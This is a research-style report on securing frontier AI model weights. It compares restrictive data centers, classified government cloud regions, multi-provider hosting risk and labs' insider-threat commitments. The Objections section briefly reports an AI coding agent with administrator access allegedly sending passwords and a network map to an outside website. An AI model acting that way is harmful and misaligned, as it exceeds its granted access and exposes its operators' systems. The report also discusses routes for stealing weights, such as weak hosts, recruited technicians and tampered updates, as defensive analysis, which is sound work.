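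Even the best design isn't enough against a dishonest host. The builder could lay a hidden cable beside the diode, and whoever controls the doors could let a team in at night. A lab could protect itself by inspecting the construction and posting its own guards at the entrance. It would then control the site without owning the land, the building or even the chips, so control of entry is a better measure of safety than legal ownership.

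A restrictive design also makes that control easier. New Carlisle needs enough technicians to keep a gigawatt of equipment running, and Amazon has to employ most of them because no lab has that many trained people. A site with 12 repair visits a year needs so few technicians that the lab could supply them itself or clear every one. A state trying to steal the weights would have fewer people to recruit, and the lab would know all of them.

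Training doesn't fit this arrangement, because engineers keep changing the software and broken machines need prompt repair. Technicians have to be in the halls every day, and the lab still depends heavily on their employer.

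## Do government cloud regions meet the standard?

Amazon, Microsoft and Google run separate versions of their clouds for the US government's classified data. RAND's SL5 benchmark calls for protection equal to what the government requires for Top Secret intelligence. If these companies can keep that intelligence from foreign spies, they might be able to protect model weights the same way.

### How classified regions differ from commercial ones

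A region is a group of data centers that a provider runs as one unit. Amazon opened GovCloud, its first region for government customers, in 2011, according to Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (2026). GovCloud holds unclassified data. In 2013 Amazon won a $600 million contract with the CIA to supply the intelligence agencies with cloud services, and in 2017 it opened its first Secret region. It now also runs several Top Secret regions. Azure Government Secret, Microsoft's equivalent for Secret data, has three regions more than 500 miles apart, and cleared US citizens operate it, according to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*. Google's product for this work, Google Distributed Cloud, can run on separate hardware with no connection to the internet or to Google's other data centers.

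The Defense Department assigns each cloud service an Impact Level based on how sensitive the data is. Its IT agency, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), sets the rules. The table compares three of the levels, using DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025).

| | Impact Level 2 | Impact Level 5 | Impact Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Public or low-risk information | Sensitive unclassified information | Classified information up to Secret |
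| Who shares the infrastructure | Anyone | Federal agencies and their contractors | Federal agencies and their contractors |
| Provider's staff | No citizenship rule | US citizens, nationals and permanent residents | US citizens with security clearances |
| Network | Internet | Private links to the department's unclassified network, often alongside internet access | Closed, with links only to classified networks |
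| Building | Ordinary data center | Ordinary data center under US jurisdiction | Building approved for classified work |

The closed network at Impact Level 6 includes the systems that administrators use. An intruder who broke into Amazon's ordinary control plane would therefore have no connection to the classified one, which is an advantage over a campus that shares a control plane with other customers. Software updates still come from outside, so an attacker could get in through a tampered update, as in the SolarWinds attack, unless someone catches the altered code on the way.

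The government investigates the provider's staff. Administrators need at least the background check for a Secret clearance, and those who could do damage across the government need the deeper check used for Top Secret. Cleaners and repair workers with no computer access need the Secret-level check or an escort. The company must also have a facility clearance or show that it can get one. The government examines a company's management as part of granting this clearance.

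The hardware and software change much less. DISA expects an Impact Level 6 service to be an "exact or close copy" of the provider's commercial one. A classified region probably has the same kinds of processors and memory modules that researchers attacked with interposers, so it relies on the guards and vetting to prevent those attacks.

### What Impact Level 6 approval tests

Before an agency can use a service, DISA has to grant the provider a provisional authorization. Assessors check the service against controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalog and extra controls for classified systems. The SL5 Standard also builds on SP 800-53. The agency then reviews its own application and accepts the remaining risk. According to the audit firm Schellman, the department also has the right to run penetration tests, in which testers try to break in, at Impact Level 6.

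An approval covers one service, not the provider as a whole. The government accredits the building separately, and the software that administrators use to operate and configure the service also goes through a separate process. These rules don't cover Top Secret systems, so an Impact Level 6 approval falls short of RAND's SL5 benchmark even on paper.

DISA wrote the rules to protect the Defense Department's information. They require only software separation between federal customers, so another agency's program could run on the same hardware as a lab's model, while the SL5 Standard reserves each weight enclave for code that the lab has signed. An assessor would also have no particular reason to work out how quickly a 2-terabyte file could leave or whether one administrator could copy it, so a lab would have to add its own requirements for both.

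### The argument from precedent

Intelligence agencies know better than any lab how a state would attack a data center, because they carry out such attacks themselves. They have still paid Amazon to store their classified data for more than a decade. There seem to be no publicly known cases of a provider's employee stealing data from the classified regions, but this is weak evidence because the government would probably classify any such theft.

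The precedent shows that a state will trust a commercial operator if it can control the operator's staff. The government investigates the technicians, can prosecute them under espionage law, and has counterintelligence officers to watch for foreign recruiters. A lab has none of these powers, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is an adequate substitute. A lab would still get some of the benefit if its host used only cleared staff.

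Classified regions are better evidence that a provider can keep out foreign spies than that it would never steal from a customer itself. A Secret document about a radar system has little commercial value to Amazon, unlike a rival's model weights.

### Why a lab can't simply move in

Classified regions are too small for frontier training. Amazon plans to spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing for the government, with a goal of 1.3 gigawatts across GovCloud and its Secret and Top Secret regions, according to Washington Technology. Those regions together would then have only about a quarter more power than the New Carlisle campus already draws, and agencies will want most of it. A classified region could more easily run a finished model than train one.

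AI labs may not qualify as customers of classified cloud regions. In 2026 Amazon opened a Secret cloud to defense contractors and some research institutions, and the arms maker Northrop Grumman was the first contractor to use it. A lab would need clearances and probably a classified contract. DISA's rules allow contractors to use Impact Level 6 (Secret) services mainly to fulfill such contracts. A lab would need the government's agreement to store a commercial model there just to keep it safe.

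Software also takes longer to reach classified regions. AWS advertises a program that helps companies deploy there "in months rather than years". An upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached Amazon's Top Secret cloud about three months after Anthropic released it in October 2024. By contrast, in September 2026 AWS (2026) was offering Claude Fable 5.1, then Anthropic's new frontier model, in the unclassified GovCloud. A three-month delay is workable for an agency waiting for a model, but not for researchers who change their training code every day.

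The citizenship rule would exclude many of those researchers. Frontier labs recruit worldwide, and a foreign citizen generally can't get a US security clearance. Foreign staff could design experiments outside and cleared colleagues could run them, but those colleagues would have to check code written by people who may know more than they do.

A disconnected network would also cut off some of the lab's own defenses. A lab that holds its wrapping key on its own premises couldn't check a server's attestation report or send it a data key, because the server would have no link to the lab. The lab would have to put a key service inside the region and staff it with cleared employees, or let the provider hold the key. It would also need cleared employees there to watch for a theft as it happens.

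### Which frontier models run there

Anthropic was the first frontier lab to have its models on the Defense Department's classified systems, through a partnership with Palantir, a data analysis company. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the model AWS named when it launched its AI service in the Top Secret cloud. In early 2026 the department labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute about military use of Claude, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026).

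On May 1, 2026, the department announced agreements to run AI from eight other companies on networks at Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7. The latter is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. The companies were Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. Some were still settling the details, and the department gave no dates, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). DefenseScoop couldn't establish which companies already had full authorization.

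The Defense Department was about to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). It has since said that it stopped using them. *Pentagon encerra uso de ferramentas de IA da Anthropic*, an article on the Brazilian site Ubiratã Online that relayed BBC reporting, said that Claude had still been in use a week earlier in Maven, Palantir's military intelligence system, and that OpenAI's tools had spread in some parts of the military.

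| Model | Where it runs | Highest data allowed | What is public by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Amazon's Top Secret cloud | Top Secret | Available from January 2025 |
| Claude in Maven | Defense Department classified networks | Classified | The department says it has stopped using Anthropic's tools |
| Claude Mythos Preview | National Security Agency | Not public | Press reports of use in May 2026 |
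| Models from the eight companies | Defense Department classified networks | Secret and above | Agreements, but no full list of models or dates |
| OpenAI's GPT models | Amazon's GovCloud | Impact Level 5 | Approved in June 2026 |
| Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok | GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal | Impact Level 5 | ChatGPT and Grok joined in August 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Amazon's GovCloud | Unclassified | Available from September 2026 |

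AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) documents the GPT approval, and Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026) covers the additions to GenAI.mil. Public sources therefore give clear evidence of recent frontier models only at the unclassified levels. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have agreed to supply models for classified networks, but which of their models run there isn't public.

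### The engineers in China

In July 2025, the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems. The department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents. Microsoft met the rule by hiring cleared Americans, called digital escorts, to stand between the engineers and the systems:

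1. An engineer in China filed a request to work on a fault.
2. An escort in the United States took the request and met the engineer on a video call.
3. The engineer sent the escort the commands.
4. The escort pasted them into the government's cloud.

The escorts often couldn't tell what the commands did. One contractor advertised the job at $18 an hour and listed a Secret clearance as the main requirement and technical skills as a bonus. Its team of about 50 handled hundreds of exchanges a month with engineers in China. A former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system said an escort would have no idea if a script whose name described it as a repair did something malicious.

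The arrangement covered data at Impact Levels 4 and 5, the most sensitive levels below classified. ProPublica later found that Microsoft had similar escorts in its Government Community Cloud, which parts of the Justice Department and other civilian agencies have used. The reports don't describe escorts in Azure Government Secret. Nobody has shown that an engineer used the access to spy, and Microsoft said its global staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems.

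Officials responsible for the department's IT didn't know about the escorts. Microsoft said it had disclosed them, but the security plan that ProPublica obtained didn't mention foreign engineers or operations in China. Assessors had approved the service based on documents that left out who was doing the work. A lab that relied on the same approval would not have known that engineers in China were maintaining its host's machines.

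In July 2025, Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers on Defense Department systems, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an investigation. That September, the department barred cloud providers from using personnel from adversarial countries on its systems, according to ProPublica. It also required escorts to be technically qualified and providers to log every command with the identities of the escort and the engineer. DISA tightened the rules again in June 2026. According to *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), by the compliance firm InfusionPoints, anyone with electronic access at Impact Levels 4 to 6 now needs a Secret-level background check, and having an escort is no longer a substitute.

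These changes close the gap that Microsoft used, but the department learned of the gap from journalists. The logs will help only if someone who understands the commands reads them. The case raises more concern about the unclassified regions than about the classified ones, where the rules already required cleared citizens. It also gives reason to doubt any approval that depends on how the provider describes itself.

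### Proposals for government help

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study of weight security, has proposed that the government build sites specifically for AI. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, argues that labs won't reach SL5 alone. They would bear only part of the harm from a theft, and a lab that spent heavily on security would fall behind competitors that didn't. He proposes three steps for data centers:

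1. The Defense and Energy Departments and the government's AI standards center would study whether an SL5 site is feasible, including whether they could retrofit existing facilities.
2. The Defense or Energy Department would build small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train large ones. These could also serve as emergency shelters for a model that turns out, after training, to be too dangerous to leave elsewhere.
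3. The government would then build full-scale sites with industry, for tens of billions of dollars. It would own them, and public-private partnerships would run them, as at the Energy Department's national laboratories.

Nevo also wants the government to share tamper-resistant hardware technology, some of which it has kept to itself. The National Security Agency (NSA), Cyber Command and the CIA would test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them with zero-days, break-ins and insiders' credentials. Agencies would speed up clearances for key employees and warn labs about foreign operations. He wants labs and agencies to have these tools ready even if they don't use them all immediately.

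The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, called for high-security data centers for the military and intelligence agencies. It recommended that the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST work with industry to write technical standards for these sites, and that agencies use more classified computing. The plan was mainly about the government's own use of AI and didn't offer labs a place to keep their weights, but labs could use the standards in contracts with commercial hosts.

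### Objections

The government has lost many secrets. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, copied a vast number of classified documents, and in 2017 WikiLeaks published hacking tools that a cleared CIA programmer had stolen from the agency. Like model weights, the tools were files that anyone could use once they were out. About a decade ago, hackers whom investigators linked to China stole the personal details of more than 22 million people, most of them applicants for security clearances, as ProPublica recounts. Those files would help a spy choose which cleared technician to approach.

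Contractors add to the risk. In October 2026, RBC-Ukraine's *Claude з правами адміна*, relaying *Wired*, reported that an Accenture employee had given an AI coding agent administrator access to an unclassified Pentagon system. The agent allegedly sent passwords and a network map to an outside website. Accenture calls the accusations baseless.

This record is weaker evidence against a small site built for one purpose. Snowden worked on networks that had to share documents among many analysts, while a site that only runs a model can keep nearly everyone away from the weights. But a training site with thousands of people coming and going would more closely resemble the systems that leaked, whoever owned it.

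The government would also gain power over the labs. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to remove safeguards on its model, citing concerns about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Ubiratã Online. The label normally applies to foreign adversaries. If the Pentagon had owned the building that held Claude's weights, it could also have locked Anthropic out or kept a copy. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, concluded from the dispute that it was irresponsible to rely on a single partner. A lab that kept its best model in one government building would also be relying on a single partner.

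The government already has legal powers over companies in an emergency, as supporters can point out, but a court order at least gives the lab a chance to object. If the government had physical possession of the machines, it could act first. Most of Nevo's other proposals avoid this problem because the government would never hold the weights. It could clear a provider's technicians, share its tamper-resistant designs and test a commercial site's defenses. A test by the NSA would still show the agency how to break in, so a lab that feared its own government would have to weigh that risk against the benefit of finding flaws.

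## What does hosting weights with several providers do to the risk?

Anthropic and OpenAI each rent computing power from at least eight companies or have signed contracts to do so. Using several hosts protects a lab if one goes bankrupt, has an outage or cuts it off, but it makes the weights easier to steal. A thief needs only one complete copy, and in practice every host that runs a model has one.

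### Who hosts Anthropic and OpenAI

Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* reported that the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 for its stock market listing included compute contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Broadcom, Nscale and Lambda, worth about $637 billion in total. All of these are hosts except Broadcom, a chip company. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Strikes $45 Billion Deal With Nscale for AI Computing Power* mentioned contracts with two other hosts, Fluidstack and the startup Volta Infra Holdings, and ITPro's *Reports* mentioned one with Oracle. OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027, so its hosts are known only from announcements and news coverage.

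The table lists companies that run machines for each lab or have agreed to do so. A dash means that coverage of the deal does not make the point clear.

| Lab | Host | Chips | Stated use | Makes rival models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon | Trainium | Training and serving | Yes |
| Anthropic | Google | TPU | Training and serving | Yes |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | Nvidia | – | Yes |
| Anthropic | SpaceXAI | Nvidia | – | Yes |
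| Anthropic | Nscale | Nvidia Vera Rubin, from late 2027 | – | No |
| Anthropic | Lambda | Nvidia | – | No |
| Anthropic | Fluidstack, Volta, Oracle | – | – | No |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | Nvidia | Training and serving | Yes |
| OpenAI | Oracle | Nvidia | Training and serving | No |
| OpenAI | CoreWeave | Nvidia | Training and serving | No |
| OpenAI | Amazon | Not Amazon's own, as of January 2026 | Training and serving | Yes |
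| OpenAI | Google | Not Google's own, as of January 2026 | Serving | Yes |
| OpenAI | Cerebras | Cerebras | Serving | No |
| OpenAI | TensorWave | AMD MI455X | – | No |
| OpenAI | SB Energy | – | – | No |

Anthropic calls Amazon its primary training partner and said in April 2026 that it was using more than a million Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's newest host is TensorWave, which will supply 457 megawatts of AMD chips over six years, according to *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026). In *Gigant zmienia strategię. Nowa faza rozwoju*, Sowa reported OpenAI's contract with Cerebras for 750 megawatts by 2028. Sowa also noted that OpenAI used Amazon's and Google's clouds without their in-house chips, though that may have changed since January.

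The table may overstate the number of places that hold weights. Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models reached Google Cloud in October, after Microsoft's exclusive license ended. But a cloud company can list a model in its catalog and send requests to machines elsewhere, so a listing doesn't prove that the company hosts the weights.

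### Renting from a rival

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to Anthropic, resell Claude, and build or sell competing models. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes the cloud providers as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" and warns investors of possible conflicts of interest, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

SpaceXAI is a more direct rival. Willison (2026) quotes the prospectus of its parent, SpaceX, which says the company was training Grok 5 at Colossus II while renting capacity to Anthropic there and at the older Colossus. A rival's engineers would know how to use stolen weights, and could do so without selling the model and exposing the theft. They could study its design, or train their own model on its answers without the limits Anthropic sets for customers.

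However, the hosts have a lot to lose. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion. SpaceXAI will receive about $3.1 billion a month, or roughly $37 billion a year, once all the capacity is running, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. An executive who ordered a theft would risk losing all of that if it were discovered. But a single employee who has a grudge or is being paid by someone abroad has no such stake.

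A campus that holds two labs' models is also a better target for a state. It isn't public whether the Claude and Grok machines at Colossus II share technicians or a control plane. If they do, one recruit there could give a state access to both labs' weights.

### Why labs spread out

Labs host weights with several providers mainly because computing is scarce. Training models and serving customers compete for the same limited supply, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Demand for Claude surprised Anthropic in 2026, and the company rushed to sign deals with SpaceX, Google and others, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. Probably no single host could have supplied that much in time. Some of the signed capacity is still years away, including several gigawatts of TPUs that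 start to arrive in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic signs multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom*.

Cost matters too. Anthropic says that using several kinds of chip lets it match each job to the most suitable hardware. OpenAI wanted to build its own sites in 2025 but would have paid a large premium to borrow the money. Tom's Hardware reported in *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers* that lenders offered better terms when a more creditworthy company, such as Oracle, signed the lease. At a planned one-gigawatt campus in Milam County, Texas, OpenAI settled for controlling the design, while SoftBank-backed SB Energy builds and operates the site.

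A lab with several suppliers can also bargain with them. Sowa described OpenAI as trying to end its dependence on any one partner. Anthropic cites resilience, since customers can keep working if one platform fails. The big clouds also bring their own customers. Haranas (2026), in *OpenAI's AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy*, quoted OpenAI's head of partnerships on the large budgets that businesses have already committed to those companies. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

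None of these reasons has to do with theft, and under the contracts, a lab that later loses confidence in a host's security can withdraw its weights but still has to pay for the machines. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cited a Reuters report that about 80 percent of an earlier $518 billion total consisted of commitments Anthropic either could not cancel or had to pay whether or not it used the capacity.

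### The arithmetic

The figures below are an illustration. Nobody has published theft rates for AI hosts, and the true numbers could be much higher or lower.

Suppose a lab stores its weights with five hosts, and each independently has a 2 percent chance of losing them to theft in a given year. The chance that all five keep the weights safe is 0.98⁵, or about 0.904, which leaves about a 9.6 percent chance of at least one theft.

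| Hosts | Calculation | Chance of theft in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One at 2% | 1 − 0.98 | 2.0% |
| Five at 2% | 1 − 0.98⁵ | 9.6% |
| Four at 2%, one at 10% | 1 − 0.98⁴ × 0.90 | 17.0% |
| One at 2%, plus a 5% chance of a flaw that exposes any host | 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 | 6.9% |
| Five at 2%, plus the same 5% flaw | 1 − 0.98⁵ × 0.95 | 14.1% |

One bad host adds more risk than several good ones. In the third row, dropping one of the four better hosts would lower the lab's risk only to 15.3 percent, while dropping the bad one would lower it to 7.8 percent. A lab that wants fewer hosts for security should therefore consider quality before number, although it often can't tell from outside which host is bad.

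### Where independence fails

Real hosts aren't independent, and the effect on the total depends on what they share.

**Shared technology** adds risk that using several hosts can't remove. An interposer attack on Intel's or AMD's processors works whichever provider runs the data center. The lab also uses its own loader and key release service at every host, so a bug in either could expose the weights at all of them. In the table, the common flaw adds 5 percentage points to the risk, minus a small overlap, whether the lab has one host or five.

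When the same attacker threatens every host, the risk is concentrated in the years when it attacks. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance each year that a capable state decides to go after the lab, and that it then has a separate 10 percent chance of success at each of five hosts. Each host's yearly risk is 2 percent, and the lab's total risk is 8.2 percent, slightly below the 9.6 percent it would be if the hosts' risks were independent. But in a year when the state does try, the lab has a 41 percent chance of losing its weights. Because the state makes no attempt in most years, several quiet years are weak evidence that the hosts are secure.

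With several hosts, a lab that learns of an intruder at one site can also stop releasing keys at the others until it understands the attack. But this depends on the host telling the lab, and a company that sells security to thousands of customers has reasons to keep quiet about a break-in. Competing hosts are also unlikely to warn each other directly.

### The attacker chooses the host

The calculation so far doesn't account for a spy choosing the weakest host. Suppose an attacker can make only one attempt against the lab with four hosts at 2 percent and one at 10 percent. If he picks a host at random, his average chance of success is 3.6 percent. If he knows which host is weakest, it is 10 percent, and the money the lab spent on improving the other four does not reduce it.

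An attacker could identify possible targets from press reports, which give the size and location of many of these deals and the age of the companies. Nscale started in 2024 as an offshoot of an Australian bitcoin miner, and Volta started in January 2026. New companies don't necessarily have bad security, but these firms have had little time to build a counterintelligence team or to learn which of their own employees behave oddly. Amazon, by contrast, has spent years removing its administrators' access to servers, and outsiders have reviewed part of that work.

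A young company needs a customer like Anthropic more than Amazon does, so it might accept the lab's guards and inspectors. The West Virginia campus where Nscale will host Claude isn't due to open until the end of 2027, so Anthropic may still be able to influence its design. But Microsoft, the first customer there, has taken 1.35 gigawatts, about three times Anthropic's share, so other companies' staff will be on the same grounds.

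### What each new host adds

Each new host adds employees whom the lab didn't hire or vet. The CBS News article *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported Anthropic's warnings that people could take jobs at the company under false identities and that outsiders could pressure its employees to share data. A spy could use the same methods at any of Anthropic's hosts. If 200 people at each of eight hosts had access that would help steal the weights, a spy could target 1,600 people.

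Using several providers also adds to the technical work of protecting weights. Anthropic runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. OpenAI uses chips from Nvidia, AMD and Cerebras, and is designing another with Broadcom. Each type of chip needs its own drivers, firmware and low-level code, so a lab that audits its Nvidia loader learns little about its TPU loader. If eight hosts each update six security-critical components once a month, the lab has 576 updates a year to examine, and must either hire more people or approve some updates on trust.

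Chips also differ in the security evidence they can provide, so a lab can't apply one strict rule everywhere. If its key service requires a signed report from the accelerator, which Nvidia's GPUs provide, the lab may have to stop using much of its Trainium capacity. If the lab makes an exception, attackers will look for machines that qualify for it.

The number of companies that own the hardware is growing too. In some of Anthropic's recent deals, a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys the chips and rents them to the lab, with Broadcom backing the debt. The first of these deals raised $35 billion. A lender that repossessed the chips after a default would probably get no weights, because accelerator memory loses its contents without power and the drives should hold only encrypted files. The lab's contract should still let it wipe the machines before anyone removes them.

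### Sites outside the United States

Hosting weights in another country could give that country's government access to them. The Volta contract gives Anthropic six years of computing power from a data center in Norway for $10 billion. OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it would use a planned one-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which G42, an Emirati company, would build.

Norway is a NATO member with independent courts, and its government seems very unlikely to steal an American company's model. The greater worry is theft by a third country. If Russian intelligence recruited a technician in Norway, the FBI could not investigate there without Norwegian help, and the technician would be subject to Norwegian law. In Abu Dhabi the host is close to the state, since G42's chairman is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. A lab could not expect G42 to resist a request from its own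 government.

A US court can order an American company to hand over data that it controls in another country, so a lab that hosts weights abroad becomes subject to a second government's powers while remaining subject to American law. It would make sense to keep the most valuable models in the United States and run only less valuable ones at foreign sites. Anthropic has said that the vast majority of the computing in its Google and Broadcom deal will be in the United States, but it hasn't said which models it will run in Norway.

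### Does diversity protect the weights?

Hosting weights with several providers limits a lab's dependence on any one vendor when it comes to outages, prices and political pressure. If Amazon stopped hosting Claude, for example, it would still run at Google.

Storing a full copy of the weights with each of two providers raises the risk of theft, because an attacker has to beat only one of them. If each provider had an independent 2 percent chance of failing, the risk would be about 4 percent. Using several vendors reduces the risk when the attacker has to beat all of them, as when Apple requires evidence from two independent roots of trust before it accepts a machine. With the same 2 percent chance for each vendor, both would fail 0.04 percent of the time.

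A lab could try to improve on both figures by splitting the model, with the early layers at one host and the later layers at another. Every new token would have to pass through both. Between sites 500 kilometers apart, the round trip takes about 5 milliseconds, which is tolerable when a user receives a token every 33 milliseconds. But a failure at either host would stop the model, and a single-facility rule like the SL5 Standard's forbids the arrangement. No lab seems to have announced such a split.

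Using several providers lets a lab move its models off a host it discovers is compromised, if it has spare capacity elsewhere. Anthropic has been short of capacity, and moving would not recover a copy of the weights that had already been stolen.

### Keeping the newest model at one site

Not every host needs every model. A lab can keep its newest weights at its most secure site and send smaller or older models to the rest. In the example with one weak host, this would cut the newest model's risk from 17 percent to 2 percent, or to 4 percent if the lab also kept a copy at an equally secure backup site.

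The main drawback of limiting the newest model to fewer sites is lost capacity. Suppose a lab has five equal sites, and demand for its newest model would fill half of their total capacity, while demand for older models would fill another 40 percent. If only one site may run the newest model, that model gets 20 percent of the capacity, so three-fifths of the demand for it goes unmet while the other four sites are half idle. The lab could fill the idle machines with research on small models or persuade customers to accept an older model, but it would lose sales, and under contracts like Anthropic's it would pay for the idle machines.

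Customers of the cloud marketplaces also expect the latest model. Amazon was offering Claude Fable 5.1 in GovCloud in September 2026, the month of its release, so Anthropic doesn't seem to keep newly released models from its hosts for long. A less costly rule would be to keep a model only at the best-protected sites for its first few months, when a stolen copy is worth most, but customers also want it most then.

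Tiering is easier before release, when the lab has no customers to serve and the weights exist only where it trains and tests the model. The lab can choose one training site carefully and keep every checkpoint there. It could also keep its largest model for internal use and sell a smaller one trained to imitate it. Someone who stole the smaller model would not have the lab's best one, though a good imitation keeps much of the original's ability.

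Anthropic will sometimes accept delays to secure its model weights. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, citing the company's prospectus, reported that it had put off pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, for a new base model by more than a month to strengthen safeguards against theft. On November 30, chief executive Dario Amodei said that pre-training of the next frontier model would wait until January (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January*, 2026). He said it could slip further if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by then (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

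According to AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model's pre-training from November to January* (2026), an automated news summary, one aim of the delay is to replace dependencies from outside parties. Those might be hosts, but they could as easily be software packages, and six weeks is too short to move a training run to a new campus.

### Moving weights and counting copies

A lab with several hosts has to move its weights regularly, and it needs to know where every copy is. A careful transfer might go like this:

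1. The lab converts the model into a separate version for each type of chip, on its own best-protected machines.
2. It encrypts each version under a different data key for each site.
3. It sends the encrypted files over a network or on a drive, and keeps the keys.
4. Machines at the new site pass attestation and receive that site's key.
5. The lab records the version, the site, the key and the date.

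Weights are especially vulnerable while being converted to another format, because the conversion program needs them decrypted. Engineers are likely to repeat the conversion whenever they find a faster format, and may leave intermediate files behind.

Sending a 2-terabyte model at 10 gigabits per second takes about 27 minutes. But allowing transfers that fast means giving up the training site's cap on outgoing data, so a lab that wants to keep the cap has to ship the weights on drives. Losing an encrypted drive on the way does little harm if the key travels separately.

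Most copies are in the memory of running machines. If each copy of the model takes 16 GPUs, a site with 50,000 GPUs holds 3,125 copies, and the number changes with every restart. No one can track them by hand, but the key service can log each key it releases, and the lab can compare that log with the machines that are running or have reported a shutdown. A mismatch might mean that a server has broken or been stolen. The log can't show copies that never went through the key service, such as a checkpoint that a researcher saved to the wrong disk.

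To trace a leak, a lab could make tiny changes to the weights that differ from site to site and don't noticeably affect the model's answers. If a copy turned up on the internet, the lab would know which host to investigate. But a thief with copies from two sites could compare them and find the changes, and the lab couldn't examine a copy that a state kept private.

Separate keys for each site also make it easier to leave a host. According to SpaceX's prospectus, either side can end the May 2026 agreements with Anthropic on 90 days' notice. Anthropic could destroy the keys for the sites those agreements cover without affecting its copies at Amazon or Google, but it would still have to shut down every machine that had the model in memory. Without its own people on site, it would have to rely on SpaceXAI to confirm that they were all off.

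## Do labs' security commitments cover the companies that host them?

Several labs publish policies on how well they will protect their weights as their models become more dangerous. In November 2025, Anthropic and one of its critics argued publicly about whether such a policy covers theft by a cloud provider's staff and executives.

### What Anthropic had promised

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It consisted of what Anthropic calls if-then commitments. If a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company would adopt stricter safeguards, and it would pause development if it couldn't. The safeguards were grouped into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs.

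Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was in force during the dispute. At ASL-3, the level that applied to its strongest models, Anthropic committed to being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers were hacktivists, criminals, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, Anthropic's own employees, and state hackers using broad, untargeted attacks. The commitment excluded state programs that target Anthropic specifically and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. It therefore roughly matched RAND's SL3 and did not cover a planned attack by a leading state.

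Anthropic treated insiders separately. It promised protection from "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process the weights, but not from "sophisticated" insiders, who have standing access to those systems or can request temporary access. Until May 14, 2025, it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic (2026) describes the change as a minor revision to a footnote.

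Anthropic gave its reasons in a changelog, now attached to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It considered the main danger at ASL-3 to be many people getting hold of a model without safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards) than through theft. In its view, the "relatively small number of employees" who could steal the weights made little difference.

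One line in version 2.2 required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards.

### Who counts as an insider?

Habryka argued that Anthropic was probably breaking this promise, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft are corporations too and could send espionage teams to their own machines. He didn't think the exclusion for state-level groups helped Anthropic, because the attack would need no state backing or unknown software flaw, and if Amazon and Google counted as state-level groups, far more than ten groups would qualify.

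Two Anthropic employees gave different answers. Jason Clinton wrote that the company had made no exceptions to ASL-3 for cloud deployments, though he seemed to expect it to treat them differently at higher levels. Holden Karnofsky replied that the threat was out of scope because of the May 2025 change. Clinton later agreed with Karnofsky in a short email to Habryka.

Karnofsky's answer holds only if a host's staff can count as "insiders". He found a definition from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that seemed to support that reading. Habryka asked between 5 and 15 people, many with a security background, and reported that all of them took the word to mean Anthropic's own people. He was 75 percent confident that a neutral judge would agree with him.

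Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's definition included 2,000 to 3,000 people, and that readers of the policy would have assumed 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorized access to the weights, and he expected the company's own staff to outnumber those who did.

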